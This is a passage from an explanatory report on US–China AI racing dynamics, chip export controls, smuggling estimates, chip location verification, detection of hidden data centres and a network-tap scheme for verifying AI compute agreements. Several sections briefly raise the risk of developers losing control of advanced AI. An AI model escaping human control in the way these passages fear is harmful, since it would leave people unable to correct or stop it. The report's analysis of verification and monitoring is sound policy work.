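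More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety does more to improve a state's chance of winning. When decisiveness is low, public knowledge of states' capabilities is safer than private knowledge, because rivals who are far apart compete less hard and close rivals have less to gain from recklessness. When decisiveness is high and the rivals are hostile enough, public knowledge is more dangerous, as in the older result. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, the switch comes when decisiveness (m) is about 6.

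They illustrate this with history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Better information might have prevented some of that race. But the public launch of Sputnik showed Americans that the Soviets were just ahead, and they hurried to launch their own satellite within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals to do the same.

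These cases don't test the model, and the missile race fits it poorly. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of its build-up came after it knew the truth. It is also hard to say how decisive an AI race would be. If automated AI research turns a small lead into a large one, the race would be highly decisive, and publishing each side's capabilities could be harmful. If espionage and distillation let followers catch up, it would be less decisive, and openness should help. Fearon's argument bears on enmity rather than decisiveness, because states that can still deter a superior rival have less to fear from losing.

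Rivals can also react to each other during the race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that advance a dangerous technology until they choose to stop, and suggest that the results may also apply to the United States and China. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and trusts the other to act rationally, both stop before the danger passes a definite limit. If they detect stopping too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, and if trust is low, they always do. When trust is moderate, faster detection can make things worse because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

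In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can slow down and speed up again. When the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. When it is high, the leader waits for safety research to catch up, even if no government forces it to. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Firms that can hide their internal models find it harder to hold back, because each could build a larger lead before the other noticed. This supports monitoring more strongly than the 2013 model counts against it, since a verifier would look for such hidden progress.

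*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which players responded to what their opponents had just done, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Players in a game aren't governments, but the result suggests that a large gap has dangers too. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the model in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a wider gap makes a race safer when enmity is low and more dangerous when it is high.

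### The Manhattan trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind such plans count against them. The plans assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and care most about survival. If so, a rival that saw the project nearing success would have a strong reason to attack it. Developers in a hurry would also be more likely to lose control of what they built. If they kept control, whoever commanded the system could overpower the courts and legislature at home.

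Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. For example, if these dangers reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5 in the earlier table, a state that is certain its rival will hold back now prefers to hold back too, since 3 is better than 2.5. If it expects the rival to race, it still races. With these numbers, it should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that the rival will do the same. A government could therefore accept the whole argument and still race because it distrusts its rival.

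Some officials won't accept every step, and those who think loss of control is unlikely, or who fear a rival's victory most, may keep the 4. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that leaders in a race would tolerate a more than 10% risk of losing control. When the physicists of the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

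### Being overtaken, going to war, and whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues first warn that the country that starts a race could be overtaken, since at most one country can win. They also think Aschenbrenner's plan needs a lot to go right. The United States would have to reach superintelligence before China attacked, and then either persuade China to join an American safety regime or disarm it without unbearable losses. It would also have to use its lead to work on safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would.

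The second danger is war. Military AI shortens the time leaders have to decide, and a weaker state that is losing ground might let a machine make launch decisions, as the Soviet "dead hand" system partly did. The race could also worsen the dispute over Taiwan and its chip factories. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to picture one nuclear power attacking another over software that seems harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and an obvious burst of automated AI research might alarm a government as much.

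As of October 2026, Rendall and colleagues did not think that China was clearly racing to superintelligence. They saw none of the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and little in China's public words or conduct to suggest that it was racing. They traced much of the talk of a race to American companies that stand to gain from it. Even Washington has been inconsistent, loosening its export controls enough for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

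China's small share of the world's compute fits the view that it isn't racing, but it might equally mean that China is racing with the chips it can get. Public statements are also weak evidence, because a government with a secret programme would have no reason to announce it. Whether China is racing matters because the case for an American sprint depends on China racing regardless. If China is still undecided, an American sprint could lead it to race.

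### Monopoly, joint project, halt or balance

Governments could arrange power over advanced AI in at least four ways: one state leads, several states run a project together, everyone stops, or rivals of similar strength hold each other in check. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate four scenarios that partly match these. They leave out the joint project and include a "light-touch" world in which private companies continue with few rules:

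| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgement. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour a halt, though they describe it as difficult to implement. The low ratings for a halt apply only if it works, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if governments tried one and failed.

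**One leading state.** This arrangement depends on the leader getting far enough ahead before anyone stops it, keeping control of its AI and using its power decently. A single project can impose the same safeguards on everyone who works there, and fewer copies of dangerous models reach criminals. Hendrycks and colleagues think it would fail at the start. In the version they criticise, the US government would gather chips and top researchers in a desert compound that satellites could easily spot and an enemy could attack. Many of the best researchers are Chinese nationals. Their main objection is that China would not wait for the result. A less conspicuous project, spread over existing companies, would avoid some of these problems, but China would still have to guess what the United States meant to do with its lead.

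States could also build advanced AI together, which would leave the partners no reason to outrun each other. In the 2013 model, merging teams lowers the risk in most cases. With an enmity of 1, a µ of 2 and no knowledge of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 60% with five teams and zero with two. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) also finds that splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources towards speed. The precedent for a joint project is discouraging, however. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan, a US proposal for international control of atomic energy. Partners would have to agree on who commands the finished system, and any of them might copy it and leave. Hendrycks and colleagues note that policymakers have shown less interest in a joint project than in a national one.

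More limited cooperation may be easier. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues want states to share alignment methods in the same way, since nobody gains when a rival loses control of its AI. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain in which the laggard gives up the dangerous technology in exchange for the leader's other discoveries. When the prize is very large, the bargain holds only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

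Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means for a general halt to frontier development, and then use it once there is political will. Researchers could then spend decades making further progress safe. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the capabilities most likely to trigger a halt, such as hacking, are the ones that armed forces want, so rivals would not trust each other to stop. This is a strong objection to a voluntary pause, but Barnett and Scher propose to monitor compute, so their plan depends on whether monitoring works and how long it keeps working as algorithms improve.

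A milder version of the idea has gained support from people with strong reasons to race. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development to give safety research time to catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon agreed, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed for a slowdown.

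**Several balanced powers.** A balance protects states from domination, because no government can dictate to the rest, but it is much less clear that it protects them from accidents. Close and hostile rivals have the most to gain from skipping precautions, and each can cause a disaster that hurts everyone. If two projects each had an independent 10% chance of losing control of their AI, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 19%. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser's carelessness, and not only the winner's, can cause a disaster.

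Rivals of equal strength are safer if each can see the other slow down and can respond if it speeds up. Hendrycks and colleagues propose the threat of sabotage as that response. Its success depends heavily on how quickly a state notices that its rival has sped up. If automated research made progress ten times faster, a government that found out four months late would already be behind by more than three years of progress at the ordinary pace.

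## Can governments tell where the AI chips are?

A government that wants early notice of a rival's progress needs to know roughly how many AI chips the rival has and where they are. The United States should be better placed than anyone to know this, because American companies design most of the world's AI chips and the US government has tried to keep the best ones out of China since October 2022. But in the most detailed public estimate of how much computing power smugglers have taken into China, the top of the range is more than five times the bottom.

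### Four years of export controls

The Commerce Department's rule of October 2022 restricted exports to China of chips above certain performance limits, so its restrictions depended on a chip's destination. A year later Commerce tightened the limits. It also blocked sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated (McGuire 2026, *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). Exporters now had to know who owned the buyer as well as where the buyer was.

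US policy then changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April it had restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier limits, but it relented in July. China then restricted H20 imports, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The US has since also let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200, with a 25% tariff. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls the record "inconsistent and mercurial".

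Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are still off limits to China. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judge that the H200 sales help Chinese developers in the short term without slowing China's effort to build its own chips, although the sales were supposed to keep Chinese companies dependent on American designs. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports.

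The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, deals with remote use. Until then, a Chinese company could generally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally buy. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. A training run the size of Grok 4's would need about 145,000 H100s for 100 days.

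Data centres that pool their resources over a network count as one, so the rule also covers a large rental split between several sites. Centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless the buyer is an American company.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the export controls, and the Justice Department prosecutes offenders. BIS relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry and visits to buyers abroad. American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). But most of the chip factories are outside the United States, and a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor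 and a reseller before anyone uses it. The rules also have gaps. McGuire notes that they do not prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

### How many chips have slipped through?

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025. This fits Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips (90% range 211,000 to 1.09 million). Many of them were faster than an H100, so Epoch AI estimates their combined computing power at 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). The median would be about a third of all the AI compute in China and 3% of the world's.

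Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. For the first, it listed the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were smuggled, a total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost 90% of that comes from two cases. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The indictment alleges that most of them went to China, but gives a specific figure, $510 million, only for shipments in April and May 2025. The other case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, then divided the result by the share of smuggling that becomes public.

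Nobody knows what share of all smuggling the list covers, and most of the uncertainty about the total comes from having to guess it. Epoch AI assumed that the share lies between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly because investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion. If 150,000 of the H100-equivalents on the list reached China, the true total is just under 190,000 if the list covers 80% of smuggling, 600,000 if it covers 25%, and 1.5 million if it covers 10%.

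The second route starts from the dealers in China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers can advertise. Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the dealers. This gave a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents over the two years, compared with 530,000 from the first route.

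Other estimates are similar. The think tank CNAS (2025) put the number for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 378,000 for both years. Agreement among the three is weaker evidence than if they were independent, because ChinaTalk's estimate started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its model of the dealers from CNAS. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) instead used Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and company registers to trace the routes, which include purchases by universities. Such records are good evidence that the routes exist but less useful for estimating a total.

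Smuggling may also matter less than official policy. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the H200s waiting in Hong Kong have nearly as much computing power as the chips Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in two years. China could have them as soon as its government agreed.

### Nvidia and Megaspeed

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and noted that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) compares the two remarks and argues that Nvidia grew by selling to everyone without needing to know where its chips ended up.

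The senators mostly wanted to know about Megaspeed, which had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, by late 2025. Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000 processors, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Under Epoch AI's model, it is possible that none of those went to China.

McGuire thinks Nvidia had plenty of warning. In November 2023, three weeks after Washington blocked sales to Chinese-owned companies everywhere, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singaporean entity. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers then and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips. It could do so without a licence because on paper it was Singaporean. In June 2025 Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do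 not sell" list, but the company kept getting chips from Nvidia's other customers.

In his written statement to the committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. This covers only what the company believed, and leaves open how hard it looked for diversion. Huang also wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling", and that Nvidia had deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect it. The senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed but did not get a number.

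In the Megaspeed case, an on-site count revealed that chips were missing, which suggests that such counts work. But the count took place after the chips had gone, and it did not show where they were.

### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification means checking where a chip is after its sale. The most promising method relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
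2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only this chip holds, and sends it back.
3. The server measures how long the exchange took and works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond (ms). The signal has to travel from the server to the chip and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 km between them. Shenzhen is some 2,600 km from Singapore, so a round trip by fibre takes at least about 26 ms. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 8 ms of sending the signal, the chip is at most 800 km away, which rules out all of China. A strict verifier would allow for radio links, in which signals travel at about 300 km per ms. The minimum for Shenzhen would then fall to about 17 ms, and a reply within 8 ms would still rule out China.

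A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy or the cable takes a roundabout route. An honest owner whose chip replies slowly would need another way to show where the chip is.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds that timing a chip's replies to a trusted server locates it much less precisely than satellite positioning but is harder to fake. The method could work on existing chips through software alone, and IAPS estimates that such a system would cost under $1 million. The lack of precision matters near a border. To prove that it had not crossed into China, a chip 150 km away would have to answer a server right next to it within 1.5 ms, and ordinary equipment delays could use up much of that time. A verifier therefore needs trusted servers close enough to the chips.

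The test locates the secret key, so it is only as reliable as the chip's protection of that key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that current chips probably aren't secure enough. A chip without an internet connection can't respond to the test, and many innocent owners keep their chips offline for security.

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between checking where a chip is, who is using it and what they are using it for. Even a perfect location test would do only the first. A chip in Malaysia could pass the test every day while a Chinese company rented it, so timing tests don't help enforce the new rule on remote access. BIS needs the cloud companies' customer records to do that.

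### Which checks are worth the money?

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, compared ways to track chips. The options were inspections in person, by mail or by video; software that keeps an inventory; and locating a chip electronically by satellite positioning, by the networks it connects to or by timing its replies. The report assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only inspections in person and timed replies met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

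To compare costs, they simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would find. In every scenario, timed replies found at least as many chips per dollar as inspections. This is probably because a server can check thousands of chips a day for almost nothing, while an inspector has to travel. The ranking is therefore fairly robust, but it doesn't show how much smuggling either method would prevent. Feldgoise calls the size of that deterrent effect "unknowable" and says that timed replies have serious limitations.

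CSET values these checks mainly as a source of leads. If a chip stops responding, or responds from the wrong place, BIS knows where to start investigating. Feldgoise expects enforcement to catch the large smuggling rings, not to stop all smuggling. Timed replies might well have flagged Megaspeed's missing chips months earlier. Someone still has to follow up each lead, so CSET recommends supplementing the checks with inspections.

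Inspections can fail too. One $120 million order in Epoch AI's database was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff, but Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether a chip has been diverted. Commerce could choose timed replies, but it could instead accept periodic audits or company statements. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the audits should be unannounced, which the bill does not require. If Commerce chose company statements, the law would add little to the arrangements that failed with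 Megaspeed.

The act is not yet law. It is one of three chip measures that supporters want to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on the day of Huang's testimony, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the bill would further restrict China's access to AI chips and that the House could vote on it within days (*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).

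The chip industry has opposed the act. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have taken a different view in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, said the company's representatives answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Foster has an interest in the bill, but Nvidia has since told the Senate that it already uses technology to detect smuggling, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend.

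Other critics think that tracking would do harm even if it worked. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argues that the technology isn't ready and that a mandate could backfire. Some compare the plan to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device from the 1990s with a built-in back door for the US government. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, answers that a location check doesn't decrypt anything, and that the chip companies would hold the data and tell the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This addresses the worry about constant government surveillance, but it may not reassure foreign customers who distrust American companies as much as the American government.

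China distrusts both. In the summer of 2025 it summoned Nvidia's representatives over American plans for location tracking and other alleged security risks in the H20 (Bloomberg, *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says*, 2025). In July 2026 Beijing called the three chip measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). This distrust matters little for export controls, because their purpose is to keep the chips out of China.

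It would matter much more for an agreement between the United States and China. China would be very unlikely to accept a system that American companies designed and ran, and the system would not cover Huawei's chips. A verifier would also need to know which building a chip was in, not just that it was in China, and this would require trusted servers in China.

### Could a large data centre stay hidden?

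If chips go missing, a verifier can look for the building that holds them. AI data centres turn almost all their electricity into heat and need large cooling equipment to remove it. Epoch AI finds big sites by looking for this equipment in satellite images and comparing the images with building permits and hardware specifications. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that researchers could also consult gas turbine permits for Colossus 2. Cooling equipment gives only a rough estimate of power use, because the estimate can change by a factor of two depending on fan speed, according to TechSpot. Permits are public in Tennessee and Mississippi, but a secret military site in any country would have no public permits to check.

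Without such documents, a verifier would have to rely more on the images. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellite monitoring as possible within a year but warns that images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and may not even distinguish data centres from factories. Infrared images could help, because a data centre that runs around the clock stays at nearly the same temperature, while many other buildings warm and cool with the working day. A warm building of the right size would justify a closer look but would not confirm that it is an AI data centre.

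Power use can also help reveal a large site, which puts a steady load on the grid that a verifier could compare with the declared activity in the area. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points to economists who used electricity consumption to question China's official growth figures. But a verifier needs the utilities' cooperation or good spies to get the data, and power use doesn't distinguish small data centres from other users.

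Sensors can also detect the vibration and noise of fans and compressors, and electromagnetic emissions from the computers. This helps most with underground sites, which satellites cannot photograph. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes such sensing as a way to confirm a suspicion about a site rather than to search a country.

Purchase records may be more useful, because they don't depend on what the building looks like. A data centre needs transformers, cooling units and network equipment as well as chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking suppliers' documents for deliveries that match no declared site. Customs records can show when this equipment crosses a border. All these records become less complete as a country makes more of its own equipment. The paper also proposes inspecting suspicious places and checking declared data centres for hidden rooms.

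Many people have to know about a large project, and any of them might talk. Suppose 500 people know about a hidden data centre and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 92%. With 50 people, it is 22%. In practice, their decisions are not independent, because they work under the same secrecy laws and fear the same punishments, so the true chances are probably lower in a police state. Still, nuclear history gives some grounds for optimism. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed the secret enrichment plant at Natanz, and in 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed another that Iran was building inside a mountain near Qom.

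Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the largest AI data centre that a state could hide. The number of data centres of each size gives some idea of how hard the search would be. *How to Catch a GPU* cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 sites above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The table combines these, and the earlier count of sites above 100 MW, with the assumptions already used for a run the size of Grok 4's:

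| Power of the site | H100s it could run | Time to train a model like Grok 4 | Data centres above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 MW | 70 | 560 years | 10,000–30,000 |
| 10 MW | 7,100 | 5.6 years | 335–1,325 |
| 100 MW | 71,000 | 7 months | about 140 |

A verifier could individually examine every known site above 100 MW, and perhaps every one above 10 MW. Nobody could do this for every site above 0.1 MW, but a site that small could not train a frontier model in a useful time. Sites between 10 and 100 MW are the difficult cases. A single 10 MW site is too slow to train a frontier model today, but if algorithms improved tenfold in a year, it could reach the same capability in about seven months. The site counts are also probably too low, especially for China, and would not include a hidden site.

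A project that escapes one of these methods may still be detected by another. A verifier who knew how many chips the factories had made could also subtract those at declared sites to learn how many were missing, without finding any hidden buildings. This looks feasible for new chips because so few companies make them.

The chips already in China are harder to count. An agreement would have to begin with China declaring its existing stocks, and other governments could check that declaration only against their own estimates. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled compute differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, about nine times what a training run like Grok 4's would need. China could leave that much compute out of its declaration without being exposed by the smuggling estimates alone.

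## Can an inspector check what a data centre is doing without learning its secrets?

An inspector walking through a data centre cannot tell by looking at the cabinets whether the chips inside are training a banned model or translating documents. To find out, the inspector needs evidence about the programs and data on the chips, which the owner has good reasons to keep secret. The computers may hold customers' medical questions, a government's military plans, or the weights of a frontier model, which a rival would like to copy.

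Researchers call the party whose computers are being inspected the prover, and the party inspecting them the verifier. In the hardest case, both are governments with world-class hackers, and each works closely with its own country's companies. A monitoring chip could solve the problem if both sides trusted it. But the prover would suspect a chip made by the verifier of leaking secrets, and the verifier would suspect a chip made by the prover of sending false reports.

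Taking the chip apart would not help an inspector much. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in June 2026, Naci Cankaya points out that researchers have made malicious changes to chips that are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival nuclear powers could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya proposes a way around this problem.

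Nuclear verification researchers made progress on protecting secrets. A system called CIVET analysed detector readings from a nuclear warhead and showed inspectors only a yes or no, so they could check the warhead without learning how it worked. AI verifiers want a similar yes or no, but to much more complicated questions. Cankaya's examples of rules governments might agree on include reporting every new model, approving models before anyone uses them, and banning uses such as covert influence campaigns.

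### Six layers of evidence

Mauricio Baker and colleagues divide the task in two in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The verifier has to check that the work the prover declares follows the rules, and that the prover does no other work, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. Drawing on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts, they describe six layers of verification:

| Layer | How it would work | Main strength | Main weakness |
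|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip keeps a protected log of what it runs | Shows the most about how the chip is used | Both sides must trust the chip and its maker |
| Network taps | Devices on the cables record data passing between chips | Can work with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use, and trusted computers repeat some of the declared work | Can work with existing chips | Needs separate trusted computers and unsolved research |
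| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | A state can do it alone | Hard for anyone else to confirm |

Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would cover each other's gaps. If three independent layers each missed half of all violations, only one violation in eight would escape all three. Real layers are not fully independent, especially the three that rely on people, who may all fear the same punishments.

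The layers that rely on people could start before the technical ones. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems, and their plan covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Even perfect verification shows only that a state kept to a rule. If the rule says that a model must score below some limit on a test of dangerous knowledge, somebody still has to judge whether the test measures the danger.

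Chip security features are the most mature of the technical layers. Some AI chips already offer confidential computing, which encrypts the work and lets the chip sign a statement about the software and model it has loaded, a process called attestation. This suits a hospital that wants to know which model a cloud company is running. It suits rival states less well, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI of a meeting in May 2026, because the verifier has to trust the company that designed the chip and manages its secret keys, and the protection is weak against skilled attackers who can handle the hardware. Current versions also work poorly with the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

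### Recording the traffic without reading it

Cankaya therefore proposes monitoring the cables and leaving the AI chips alone. A secret computation is of little use to its owner unless the results get out, so a verifier who can account for everything that leaves a group of computers has a good idea of what those computers did.

The method relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a computer calculates from data. Under one common standard, a hash is 32 bytes long whether the data is one sentence or a terabyte of model weights. The same data always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.

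Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The design would handle the request like this:

1. The question enters a group of perhaps a few hundred chips through a monitored cable, and the answer leaves the same way. The group has no other connection to the outside world.
2. A device on the cable, known as a network tap, turns every batch of passing traffic into a hash. It does not interpret the traffic, so it has no record that this batch concerned a contract.
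3. The hashes go to the verifier. The prover receives an identical copy and recalculates them, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
4. The prover keeps the original traffic, along with a log of what the computers were doing at the time.
5. Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and demands the data behind them.
6. The prover loads that data into a sealed group of computers inside the data centre. They check that it matches the hashes. The prover can't substitute a more innocent conversation, because the verifier has held the hashes since the day the traffic passed.
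7. The sealed computers give the customer's question to the model that the prover says it used, and check that the same answer comes out.
8. They also check whether the work was inference or training, whether the model was an approved one, and whether the use was allowed.
9. If they agree with each other, they release a short verdict to both sides.

The verifier learns that the sampled work was permitted, and never sees the contract, the summary or the model.

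The design still needs parts that both sides can trust, but they are very simple. Cankaya would copy the traffic with optical splitters, which in their simplest form are strands of glass fibre fused together. An inspector can examine one under a microscope, and it contains no electronics that could hide a malicious program.

Inside the sealed area, each side relies on its own computers. Cankaya recommends at least three sets from different suppliers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three receive the same data, and nothing leaves unless their verdicts match. These computers can also use fast AI chips that nobody trusts. A small, trusted computer gives the chip the customer's question but withholds the recorded answer, so the chip can only produce a matching answer by doing the work.

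If the prover can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the data matches but the computation gives a different answer, or if the sealed computers produce different results, the audit ends without a verdict and the two sides have to investigate.

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 cost $47 billion to build, 1% of which is $470 million. The system would replace an inspector who reads the prover's files, but people would still have to guard the equipment, check the doors and cables, watch who goes in and out, and take random components away for examination.

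### Why a cheat who must stay hidden is easier to deter

A computer system under open attack has to withstand every attempt, because an attacker who fails can try again. A state that cheats on a treaty usually wants to stay in it, because its rivals will keep their promises only while they believe it is keeping its own. The cheating state therefore has to escape detection every time. If each violation has a 2% chance of being detected, a state that commits 100 of them has an 87% chance of being caught at least once.

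Cankaya takes this idea from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, is greater than the expected gain. If a state would lose 20 times what it hoped to gain, any chance of detection above 5% is enough to deter it. A verifier can therefore rely on several imperfect checks.

Monitoring is less likely to deter a government that expects cheating to bring it a decisive strategic advantage. Such a government might accept a high risk of exposure, particularly if it doubted that anyone would punish it. It might also stop hiding and expel the inspectors. The monitoring would then have given other states a warning, and they would have to decide how to respond.

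### How many checks are enough?

Suppose a fraction f of the recorded work breaks the rules and the verifier checks n randomly chosen pieces. Each check misses the violations with probability 1 − f, so all n miss them with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore 1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the work is illicit, 300 checks all miss it with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%, so they catch it about 95% of the time. Other combinations give these results:

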